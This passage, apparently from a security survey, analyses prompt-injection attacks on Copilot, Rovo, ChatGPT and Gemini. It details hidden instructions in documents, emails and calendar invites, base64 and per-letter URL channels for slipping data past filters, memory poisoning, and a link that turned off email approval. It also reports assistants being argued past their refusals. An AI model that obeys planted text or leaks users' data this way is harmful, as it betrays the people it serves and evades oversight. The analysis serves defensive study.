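SearchLeak exposed a company's data, while Reprompt exposed a consumer's. Unlike Reprompt, it did not need Copilot itself to open a suspicious address. Taler points out that the race condition and the forged request are types of bug that engineers have known about for years. He argues that without the link, an attacker could not have put the picture code into Copilot's answer.

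Taler does not say when he reported the flaw to Microsoft. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates Microsoft's CVE number for the flaw to 30 April 2026. Microsoft may have known of the flaw by then, but companies can also reserve CVE numbers before they need them. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), says that the company had already fully mitigated the flaw and that customers did not need to take any action.

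Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The difference is probably due to the victim's click, which Microsoft treats as a condition of the attack in its score. The same formula with no user action gives exactly 7.5, and STAR Labs (2026) lists the required user interaction as none in its entry for the flaw.

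### CoSnitch: a parameter that Copilot helped to reveal

CoSnitch affected the consumer edition of Copilot, as Reprompt had, although press accounts disagree about this. Fame Systems' *CoSnitch* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *Copilot випадково відкрив хакерам секретну команду* name Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, while Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) names Copilot Personal. Microsoft's advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, lists the affected product as "Copilot Web", whereas its SearchLeak advisory names M365 Copilot. Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026) also relays Microsoft's statement to the news site Dark Reading that enterprise customers were unaffected.

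Varonis may have caused some of the confusion by warning in its introduction about data leaving "enterprises". Company data could still leave through the consumer edition if an employee connected a work account to it.

In the version of Copilot that Varonis describes, the ordinary parameter only filled the prompt box, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers asked Copilot how to run a request without that step. Copilot replied that this was impossible and gave technical reasons. The researchers based a follow-up question on each reason, and Copilot eventually described an undocumented parameter and the protections that had supposedly disabled it. When they added the parameter to a link, the request ran as soon as the page loaded.

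Varonis calls this method meta-hacking. Language models often produce plausible but false technical details, so the evidence here is the working link, not Copilot's description of itself. Varonis does not explain how Copilot got the information about the parameter.

CoSnitch could reach more data than Reprompt because it also used connectors, which let Copilot search Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive if the user had linked them. Copilot could also search its own memory and earlier chats. In one test it retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Like Reprompt, CoSnitch sent data out through Copilot's page-fetching tool, but Copilot first converted the data to base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. According to Varonis, this helped the data get past filters that look for passwords and keys in outgoing requests.

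CoSnitch also altered Copilot's persistent memory through indirect prompt injection, which did not require a link containing a request. When the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and saved the attacker's text to its memory. Varonis says a request from a link could also write to memory, but its detailed demonstration uses the web page. Researchers have poisoned ChatGPT's memory too.

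Copilot kept using the saved text until the user found and deleted it. Changing a password did not remove the text, because it was stored with the user's Copilot account. Varonis shows an altered Copilot telling its user that a known vulnerability posed no risk. An attacker could gain from this without taking any data, for instance by discouraging someone from installing a security update.

CoSnitch has a CVSS score of 8.8, higher than SearchLeak's, and the memory attack may partly explain the difference. Microsoft counted only the loss of confidential data for SearchLeak, but also counted harm to the system's integrity and availability for CoSnitch, though the advisory does not explain those ratings.

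Varonis says it reported CoSnitch in December 2025, while Techzine gives November. Techzine also reports that Microsoft first stopped text in the link from going straight into the input box in February 2026, then made larger repairs in August. Microsoft published its advisory on 18 August 2026 and said it had fully mitigated the flaw. The advisory credits Spandan Pokhrel and Microsoft's own Anshuman Goel alongside Lior Adar of Varonis, so Varonis may not have been the only one to find it.

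Microsoft recorded no exploitation of CoSnitch, and Varonis had seen no evidence of any. Neither company describes the August fix. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* speculates that Microsoft instructed Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That change alone would have left the parameter working for anyone who already knew about it.

### RovoBlast: the same entry in Atlassian's assistant

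Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track work, and Confluence, which they use for internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both and can connect to outside services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Atlassian's catalogue of connectors covers more than 50 platforms.

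Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link to Atlassian's site that opened Rovo's chat and ran a request contained in the link's address, without showing a warning or asking for confirmation. The link normally included an identifier for the victim's organisation, but if an attacker left it blank, Atlassian's site would send the victim to their default organisation. The same link could therefore work against people at different companies.

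The researchers asked Rovo what it could read, and also learned from it about ResearchAgent, a built-in tool that browses websites in several steps without further instructions. Rovo could collect internal data and pass it to this tool, which sent it to an outside site. An assistant's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, but Varonis also tested the attack. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* lists three demonstrations, which extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data.

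Reprompt needed repeated requests to defeat Copilot's check on outgoing data. With Rovo, Varonis found that one request was usually enough and that most attempts needed little or no work to get around safeguards. Varonis doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate for Rovo or the three Copilot attacks.

Varonis published its account on 7 August 2026 and said Atlassian had already fixed the flaw, but did not say when it was reported or fixed. Atlassian spoke more generally to SecurityWeek, saying it was helping customers put protective controls in place and working on further solutions. It compared the attack to phishing and said it works only if a user provides Rovo with untrusted content. That description is generous to Atlassian, because Rovo ran a stranger's request after one click on Atlassian's own site.

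Two days earlier, PromptArmor had published another attack on Rovo, which The Hacker News (2026) compares with RovoBlast. PromptArmor hid its instructions in an uploaded file. When Rovo read the file, it gathered internal data and sent it out in a web address. PromptArmor's report is the only source for the claim that this worked even with Rovo's web-search option switched off. Stopping Rovo from running requests in links would not affect this attack, because the instructions come from the file. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix for the file attack after 5 August 2026.

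### One failed repair or several flaws

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal | Atlassian Rovo |
| Exit | Copilot's page-fetching tool | Browser picture request, relayed by Bing | Copilot's page-fetching tool | Rovo's browsing agent |
| Reported to product vendor | 31 August 2025 | No date published | December 2025 (Varonis) or November (Techzine) | No date published |
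| Fixed, according to the vendor or Varonis | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | First change in February 2026 (Techzine); full fix by 18 August 2026 | Before 7 August 2026 |

Among these attacks, Reprompt and CoSnitch are the closest to an example of a failed fix. Both used a link to run requests in the consumer Copilot and took data out with the same tool. But Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft released the January fix for Reprompt, so CoSnitch cannot have been a way around the finished fix. The January fix may have stopped Reprompt completely and still left users exposed to a closely related attack.

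In January 2026 Varonis wrote that text in the ordinary parameter ran immediately, but in its account of CoSnitch it wrote that such text only filled the box. Microsoft presumably changed this at some point, but neither account gives a date. If the change came before December 2025 as an early part of the Reprompt repair, CoSnitch did get round part of that repair. It is also unclear whether the CoSnitch link still worked between February and August, since it would have had no request to run if the February change did what Techzine describes.

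SearchLeak was a separate flaw that affected a different product and involved two browser bugs with no equivalent in Reprompt. Microsoft had known since August 2025 that an attacker could use a link carrying a hidden request against the consumer Copilot, yet Enterprise Search still ran requests from links when Varonis tested it. A thorough response to Reprompt would have included checking other Copilot products for the same parameter. If Microsoft did check, it either missed Enterprise Search or had not finished fixing it.

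The way SearchLeak sent data out provides better evidence of an incomplete fix. Microsoft said it had fully mitigated SearchLeak by 4 June 2026, but ReLeak, which Cato reported later that summer, also sent data out through Bing. Microsoft may have fixed the link or the race condition but not the Bing relay, or Cato may have found another Bing service that could relay data. Either way, an attacker who could get an image into Copilot's answer by other means could still send data out through Bing.

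Atlassian had made the same design choice as Microsoft, and its site was still running requests from links when Varonis tested it. RovoBlast therefore cannot be a failure of any Microsoft repair, and the four attacks are better understood as separate flaws of one kind than as one repair that kept failing. A vendor can remove this kind of flaw by waiting to run text from a link until the user has seen it and pressed a key. Microsoft appears to have gone further in the consumer Copilot in February 2026, when it stopped links from filling the prompt box at all. Neither Taler nor Microsoft says whether Enterprise Search now works that way.

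## Documents and emails that steer ChatGPT: AgentFlayer, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two security companies published three attacks that steered ChatGPT with text planted in documents and emails. Zenity presented AgentFlayer at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, and Radware published ShadowLeak that September and ZombieAgent in January 2026. In all three, ChatGPT read private data through a connector and leaked the data through the web addresses it loaded. OpenAI responded by tightening its rules on which addresses ChatGPT may load.

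### AgentFlayer: a summary that became a search for keys

In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attacker shares an ordinary-looking document with the victim. It contains a paragraph in tiny white type that a person won't notice but ChatGPT reads like any other text. The victim uploads the document and asks for a summary.

According to the hidden paragraph, the request for a summary was a mistake, and the user was a developer with a deadline who needed API keys from Google Drive. API keys are passwords that programs use to log in to other services. ChatGPT searched the connected Drive, found the keys and put them in the address of a picture in its answer. The victim's browser then requested the picture, which sent the keys along with the request. Zenity wrapped the instructions in a story because ChatGPT tends to refuse to handle sensitive information when it is given no reason to. The paragraph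 also began with fake end-of-document markers, which exploit the weakness of source markers that Ye and colleagues later measured.

Zenity calls the attack zero-click because the victim does nothing more after uploading the file. Radware, which uses the same route in ZombieAgent, calls it one-click. Radware's label fits better because the victim has to upload something the attacker sent. Zenity adds that a malicious employee could plant the text in many of a company's internal documents, which colleagues would have less reason to distrust.

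The stolen data had to fit inside an image's web address. Web servers commonly reject addresses longer than several thousand characters, so one image could carry a few keys or a short passage but not a long contract. An attacker might get more out with several images, though Zenity doesn't demonstrate this. Even within the limit, an attacker could steal a key that may give access to a whole database.

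### OpenAI's check on picture addresses

Zenity's first attempt failed. ChatGPT displays a picture only after an OpenAI service called url_safe approves the picture's address, and the service did not approve Zenity's test server.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger recalls reporting the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023, when the company had no bounty programme and showed little interest in fixing it. He also reported it to Microsoft, which restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI introduced the url_safe check in December 2023. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found the design a bit weird, since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside domains.

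Researchers had to work out by experiment how url_safe decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger presented several ways to bypass it at Black Hat Europe in 2024. He also found that OpenAI had left the check out of some products, including the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

Zenity got past it with Azure Blob, a Microsoft file storage service open to any customer. ChatGPT displayed pictures stored there, and Azure customers can log every request for their files, including anything added to the end of the address. Zenity stored a harmless picture, and the planted text made ChatGPT add the keys to the picture's address, so they appeared in Zenity's log. Unlike EchoLeak, AgentFlayer didn't need a Microsoft service to pass the request on to the attacker's server, because the attacker could log requests for their own files on the trusted domain. The attack on Superhuman AI used Google Forms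 in much the same way.

Zenity gives no date for a fix. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025, stopping attacks that researchers had shown at Black Hat, but he doesn't mention AgentFlayer by name.

### ShadowLeak: data leaving from OpenAI's servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The user gives Deep Research a topic, and it reads for five to 30 minutes before delivering a report with sources. It can read the user's Gmail as well as the web if the user allows both.

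In Radware's demonstration, the attacker sends an email that appears to be about a company restructuring. The email contains instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the mailbox, which the attacker can hide with tiny or white type. The user later asks Deep Research to study the day's emails about a new employee. Deep Research reads the attacker's email along with the genuine ones, then opens a page on the attacker's server using a URL that contains the encoded name and home address. The user never has to open the email, so this attack is zero-click in the usual sense.

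AgentFlayer and EchoLeak both relied on the victim's browser to request an image. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research's own browsing tool made the request from OpenAI's servers. The request therefore didn't pass through the company's network or its employees' laptops and browsers, where the company could have monitored or restricted it. The employee saw nothing because the theft didn't depend on displaying anything. The researchers told The Record that the traffic would look from outside like sanctioned assistant activity.

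Moving the attack to OpenAI's servers also let the attacker avoid url_safe. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open, so it didn't need a trusted domain like Azure Blob.

Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and also refused when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. The researchers then questioned the agent about its tools and read its displayed reasoning to see where it was stopping. They concluded that the model was fairly easy to persuade and that the software carrying out its requests was the harder obstacle. That software blocked suspicious addresses inconsistently, so telling the agent to keep trying made the attack succeed more often.

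The last obstacle was that Deep Research wouldn't put readable personal data into a web address. Radware's email presented base64 encoding as a way to protect the data, and the model encoded it, so the next layer of software received only the encoded string. CoSnitch later used base64 encoding on Copilot.

A filter could decode outgoing text before checking it, but it would have to recognise every encoding a model can produce. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested such a filter on a tool-using assistant that was supposed to keep a secret. The attack always succeeded when the assistant encoded the secret in ROT13, a simple letter substitution that the filter had not been set up to decode.

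Radware claims a success rate of 100 per cent in repeated tests. OpenAI later quoted part of the same email, crediting only external researchers, and said that it worked 50 per cent of the time in testing with one particular user request. Neither company says how many trials it ran. Both figures may be right, because Radware had several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. Even a 50 per cent success rate would be enough for an attacker who can email thousands of people.

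Radware expects the same method to work through other connectors, such as Google Drive, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and GitHub, but it demonstrated the attack only with Gmail. It recommends removing hidden text from emails before the assistant reads them, but says this has limited value. An attacker can also leave the instructions visible and rely on the user not to read the email. Radware has more confidence in software that checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request. Its account ends by inviting readers to try a product for protecting agents.

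### When OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for vendors. Radware says OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

Press accounts give different dates for the repair. The Hacker News (2025) puts it in early August, while Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* says OpenAI confirmed that the issue "had been resolved on September 3". September 3 could be the date of the repair or of the confirmation, and Radware's timeline supports the confirmation. The August date comes from Radware, not OpenAI, and presumably reflects when the researchers noticed that their attack had stopped working.

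Radware published *ShadowLeak* on 18 September 2025, calling the attack the first of its kind against ChatGPT. Eight days later, the company reported a way around OpenAI's defences.

### ZombieAgent: spelling with fixed addresses

AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak both needed ChatGPT to add stolen data to a web address. OpenAI responded with a rule against this. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would then open an address only exactly as provided, even when instructed to add something to it.

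Zvika Babo, who had also worked on ShadowLeak, found a way to send data without changing a web address. His email contained a list with one address for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. When the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail, ChatGPT read the email, found the sensitive data and opened the matching addresses in order. To send "Oslo", it would open the addresses for O, S, L and O. The sequence of visits revealed the word, as it later did in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude. As in ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers.

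ChatGPT followed the new rule throughout, which prevented it from writing data into an address, but its choice of address still carried information. If an attacker offers *n* addresses and the assistant opens one, the attacker learns at most log₂ *n* bits from the choice, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With one address for each of 26 letters, ten digits and a space, *n* is 37, and each opening conveys at most about 5.2 bits. A series of *k* openings conveys at most *k* × log₂ *n* bits, enough to distinguish *n*ᵏ messages.

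Suppose the attacker wants a six-digit login code. There are a million possible codes, so the code contains log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. The number of openings required depends on how many addresses the attacker supplies:

| Addresses supplied | Bits per opening, at most | Fewest openings for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

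Four openings are enough with 37 addresses because 37⁴ is 1,874,161, more than a million. Babo's simpler method needs six because it uses one opening for each digit. Ordinary writing also conveys less than the maximum, because some letters are much more common than others and a reader can often guess the next one.

OpenAI's rule did make theft slower. Each base64 character carries six bits, so an attack like ShadowLeak could send 1,800 bits in one request with 300 characters of encoded data. With 37 fixed addresses, sending the same amount would take about 346 requests. This makes it impractical to steal long documents, but an attacker could still easily steal a name, a password or a login code.

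According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger had already described the idea of using one address per letter in 2023 and pointed out two difficulties. Requests can arrive in the wrong order, and a browser may reuse its stored copy of a page instead of requesting it again, which would lose the second O in "Oslo".

To record the order of the characters, Babo supplied a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. This should also prevent the loss of repeated letters, because the two Os would have different addresses. Each position needed 36 addresses for the letters and digits, so ten positions required 360, or 370 if the space also had an address for each position. Choosing one of 370 addresses conveys about 8.5 bits, but 3.3 of those identify the position, so each character still conveys 5.2.

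Babo reported the attack through Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025 and sent an improved version three days later, for which Radware again claims 100 per cent success. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded it to OpenAI. By late October Radware was asking for an update, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026. Connectors also left beta in December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, and OpenAI now calls them apps.

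Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed on 16 December. Its timeline lists only one date for the fix, although the report covered several attacks, including one that continued the theft in later conversations.

### Persistence through memory

ChatGPT's persistent memory is on by default. OpenAI had already tried to keep attackers from combining memory with connectors. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory there. It also would not open an attacker's address found in memory.

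Babo got around both restrictions with a file that the victim had to upload. ChatGPT could still follow instructions in an uploaded file to change its memory, and Babo's file made it store two rules. The first was to look for an email from the attacker with a particular subject line, and follow the instructions in it, every time the user sent a message. The second was to save to memory anything sensitive the user mentioned.

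The stored rules contained no web addresses because those were in the attacker's email. ChatGPT could not use a connector and then memory, but it could read memory and then use a connector. After the victim uploaded the file once, ChatGPT read the stored rules at the start of each exchange, fetched the attacker's email and sent out the data before answering the user. This continued in new chats.

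An attacker could presumably change the task by sending another email with the same subject line, though Radware doesn't describe doing so. Users could end the attack by deleting the stored rules, if they noticed them.

Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading and potentially harmful medical advice. Like the false reassurance that Varonis planted in Copilot's memory, this attack works without sending any data out.

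### The claimed spread between mailboxes

Radware also claims that ZombieAgent could spread from one mailbox to another. A malicious email made ChatGPT collect email addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server. The server then automatically sent the same email to each address.

Radware's documents differ on what sends the new emails. In the technical account, the attacker's server sends them. *ZombieAgent* (2026), an advisory published the same day, says the compromised assistant can forward them itself. The technical account is the better guide because it explains how the attack worked.

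Radware (2026) also said in a press release that a single email "could" start a worm-like campaign inside an organisation. It doesn't report how many mailboxes its demonstration passed through. For the attack to spread, each new recipient must have connected ChatGPT to their mailbox and must ask it to do something with their mail, and the attack must then work. If each victim's inbox yields ten addresses, the number of victims grows only if more than one recipient in ten meets all these conditions. Sending the addresses out is also slow, because ten addresses of 25 characters each would take about 250 openings.

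There is no good evidence that criminals used ZombieAgent, although an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that thefts occurred.

### OpenAI's next rule, and the choice that remains

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published its rule that ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses an independent crawler has already seen. Addresses invented for an attack, like those on Babo's list, would fail that test. OpenAI says it preferred this rule to a strict list of trusted sites partly because such a list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

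OpenAI doesn't mention ZombieAgent in its post or say when the rule took effect, so it is unclear whether the rule was the December fix. Rehberger says the measures OpenAI explained in its technical paper were the ones it had added around August 2025. If so, some form of the rule already existed when Babo reported his attack in September. Perhaps it did not yet cover the tool Babo used, or perhaps the crawler had already seen his addresses.

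In March 2026, OpenAI called the mechanism Safe Url and said it also covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The company compared an assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer limits the refunds instead of expecting the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI said filters that try to recognise planted instructions usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

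Safe Url makes an attack like ZombieAgent harder, but an assistant can still send information by choosing which public addresses to open. Rehberger points out on Embrace The Red that a large blog probably already has 36 pages in OpenAI's index, enough for every letter and digit. An attacker with such a blog could assign a character to each page and explain the code in the planted text. With 4,096 indexed pages, each page the assistant opens could convey 12 bits. Rehberger says OpenAI's own paper acknowledges this weakness. However, the attacker now needs a site whose pages the crawler has already visited.

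Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from requesting the same address more than once in a session, either by refusing repeat visits or by reusing a stored copy. If ChatGPT could open each of 37 addresses only once, and the attacker couldn't rely on the order, the attacker would learn only which ones it had opened, which is at most 37 bits, or about seven characters. But Babo's numbered addresses already avoid repetition, so an attacker could get around this limit by supplying more of them. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already had such a limit.

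He also worries that developers at OpenAI may not apply the rule everywhere, as happened with the macOS and iOS apps. PromptArmor found a similar gap in the website where developers review logs from applications built on OpenAI's models. The site displayed images from the logged answers, and displaying them could send out data even if the developer had blocked images in the application.

### ChatGPT after the new rule

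*The Framing Gap*, published in August 2026, suggests that ChatGPT had become harder to attack. ChatGPT didn't leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials, while an OpenAI model accessed directly through the company's programming interface leaked it up to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't say whether Safe Url, the model's refusals or something else prevented the leaks. With no leaks in 48 trials, the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as about 6 per cent by the usual statistical standard. The trials are also weak evidence about kinds of attack that the researchers didn't try.

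Zenity had published one such attack, AgentForger, in July 2026. It used a link carrying a hidden request, like the attacks Varonis found on Copilot. The link opened the part of ChatGPT where employees build Workspace Agents, assistants that can carry out tasks on their own. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes AgentForger as a form of cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker uses a victim's signed-in browser to submit a request the victim didn't intend.

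After the victim clicked the link, the builder created an agent and gave it the victim's connectors, including Outlook. Zenity Labs explains that no new consent screen appeared because the victim had already authorised these connectors. ChatGPT normally asks for the user's approval before such an agent sends an email, but the request in the link also included an instruction to turn off this approval for Outlook, and the builder did so.

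The new agent could keep working for the attacker long after the click. It could also send stolen data in an ordinary email from the victim's own account, and OpenAI's rules on loading web addresses would not apply to that email. Zenity's announcement of 23 July 2026, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, said that OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Before the fix, the attack could have affected any organisation that used Workspace Agents with authorised connectors.

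## Calendar invitations and notifications that steer Gemini

Google's assistant, Gemini, can edit a user's calendar, control lights and heating through Google Home, and open other apps on an Android phone. This gives an attacker more ways to act than the agent in AgentForger, which could send email from the victim's account. Between August 2025 and June 2026, researchers published three accounts of attacks that used Gemini's abilities. The attacks in two of them start with a calendar invitation, and those in the third start with a phone notification.

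### How an invitation reaches Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, attacked Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant. The attacker needs only the victim's email address. Depending on the user's setting, Google Calendar automatically adds all invitations, adds only those from known senders, or waits until the user responds. Nassi, Cohen and Yair assume that most people keep the default, but they don't measure this. Stricter settings would do little against a spouse or a colleague, whom they include among the possible attackers.

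The attacker puts instructions in a calendar event's title. When the victim asks Gemini what is on this week, Gemini fetches the week's events and reads the planted title with the others. The victim may never see that title because, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, Gemini read every event but displayed only five and put the rest behind a "Show more" button. The researchers also made some of the attacks work through an email's subject line.

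The researchers call this a half-click attack, though it is zero-click by the usual definition. Their reason is that the victim has to ask Gemini about the calendar, but many people do that several times a day.

### Waiting for a word of thanks

Gemini consists of several agents, each with its own tools. One handles the calendar, another handles Google Home, and one called Utilities handles the phone's functions. A central model, the orchestrator, plans how to answer the user and calls the agents it needs. Google had limited what an agent could do by itself. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent shared only its output, not its working text.

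A list of events includes their titles, so the calendar agent's output carried the planted title to the orchestrator. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) explains that Google's defences still prevented planted text from starting an unrelated agent immediately, so the researchers instructed Gemini to wait until the user said thanks or something similar. By then the orchestrator was handling a new message from the user, and it called Google Home to open a window. Johann Rehberger, who had reported ChatGPT's picture leak in 2023, was the first to publish this technique, which he called delayed tool invocation.

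### What the researchers demonstrated

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios in five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user in the current conversation.
- Long-term memory poisoning changes Gemini's persistent memory.
- Tool misuse turns the agent that read the planted text against the user. The calendar agent, for example, deleted an event.
- Automatic agent invocation reaches a different agent, such as the one for Google Home.
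- Automatic app invocation opens other apps on the phone, and works only on Android.

Using their own accounts and surroundings, the researchers got Gemini to open windows and turn on a boiler and lights. On a phone, Gemini opened a link that started Zoom and streamed the user's video to the attacker's meeting. It also opened a web page whose server could estimate the user's location from the phone's IP address and start a download.

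To steal data, the researchers put it into a web address, as in most of the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT. Two invitations together made Gemini build an address containing the titles of six meetings and open it in the phone's browser. A planted email did the same with the subject line of one message. The researchers call this the exfiltration of emails, but they don't report taking the body of any message.

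Nassi, Cohen and Yair say they demonstrated all 14 scenarios and recorded videos of them, but their descriptions support only 11. The other three are phishing, a worm and false information in Gemini's memory. The phishing scenario extends the spam test, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied a link. An attacker could have linked to a fake login page instead. They also propose a worm that would steal contacts from each mailbox and email the same instructions to them, but they did not run it. For false memories, they cite Rehberger's earlier work, and SafeBreach later wrote that the 2025 attack had failed to make Gemini save anything to memory. Their website lists nine outcomes, which don't include any of these three.

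The paper gives no success rates, so the demonstrations establish that each attack could work, not how often it did.

### How the authors scored the risk

The researchers adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each scenario's harm to the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy on a scale from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four ratings as the impact. For example, opening a window rates severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy because someone could photograph the resident, so its impact is critical.

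They calculated likelihood as the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. In most scenarios, the attacker needs an ordinary laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no special opportunity (3), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day of preparation (3). The victim has to ask a common question (2). These scores average 2.5, and they call anything 2.4 or higher "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the victim also has to type in personal details.

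A matrix combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating. For example, a very likely attack is a critical risk if its impact is critical and a high risk if its impact is moderate.

| Risk rating | Demonstrated | Estimated or cited from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video through Zoom; taking email data | Worm |
| Very high | Taking meeting titles | Phishing |
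| High | Abusive answers; switching on the boiler; controlling lights; locating the user | None |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding events; starting a download | None |
| Low | None | False information in memory |

The paper gives the share of threats rated high or above as 73 per cent, although ten of 14 is 71 per cent. Without the three undemonstrated scenarios, the share is eight of 11, or 73 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on them.

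It depends more on how the authors define likelihood. None of the six scores measures how often an attack works, so an attack that fails nine times in ten can score as high as one that always succeeds. "Very likely" means that an attacker would need few resources and little help from the victim, not that anyone will probably try the attack.

Nassi and colleagues then estimated how far a combination of five defences would reduce the risk:

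- keeping each agent's context separate;
- checking what goes into and comes out of the agents;
- comparing what Gemini would do with and without the outside text;
- controlling which actions can follow the reading of outside text, partly by asking the user;
- limiting how many agents or tools can run in response to one request.

They judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of AI processors, expert skills, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. This lowers the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, and no scenario rates above medium.

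That score is just below 1.2, where the authors' category changes from "unlikely" to "moderately likely". One more point on any factor except opportunity, which already has the maximum score of 3, would move it into the higher category and return the critical-impact scenarios to a high rating. The estimate is also untested, and it reflects the authors' judgement of defences they proposed, which only partly overlap with those Google deployed.

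### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences, a period that ended on 23 May. On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include a statement in the paper, which came out in August with the statement printed in full.

In the statement, Google says it had introduced user confirmations for sensitive actions, injection classifiers and stronger handling of suspicious web addresses. It says it had also rerun the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, and had deployed the defences to all users before publication. Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on its live products.

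On 13 June, Google had described its protections in more detail in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). In addition to training Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions, the company listed five layers:

1. Injection classifiers screen emails, files and other content. Google was still rolling these out.
2. Reminders around the retrieved content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
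3. Gemini doesn't display pictures from outside addresses. It also removes links that look unsafe, partly by consulting Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
5. A notice tells the user when one of the defences has blocked something.

Google says the third layer prevents EchoLeak's method of leaking data through images from working on Gemini. But blocking images would not have stopped the theft of meeting titles, because Gemini leaked them by opening a web address in the phone's browser. To stop that theft, Google needed either the link check or a confirmation before Gemini opened another app.

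### Private meetings in a new calendar event

The security company Miggo found a way to take data out of Gemini without using a web address. Miggo published the finding on 19 January 2026, and SiliconANGLE covered it the same day in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*.

Miggo's attack also used an invitation, but put the instructions in the event's description. They took effect when the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini summarised all the victim's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It then told the victim the time was free.

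The attacker could read the summary by looking at the new event in Google Calendar. No browser or tool had to contact the attacker's server, because Calendar itself stored and displayed the data. Miggo says the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar configurations, but doesn't specify which ones. A likely case is a company where colleagues can see the details of each other's ordinary events but not private ones. An outsider would normally see neither, so the attack may have been most useful to a colleague or to someone who had taken over a colleague's account.

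The attack used no pictures or links, so the checks Google runs on those did not apply. Google's injection classifier missed the instructions, which Miggo had written to resemble a plausible user request. The Hacker News quotes Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, as saying that vulnerabilities now also exist in "language, context, and AI behavior at runtime".

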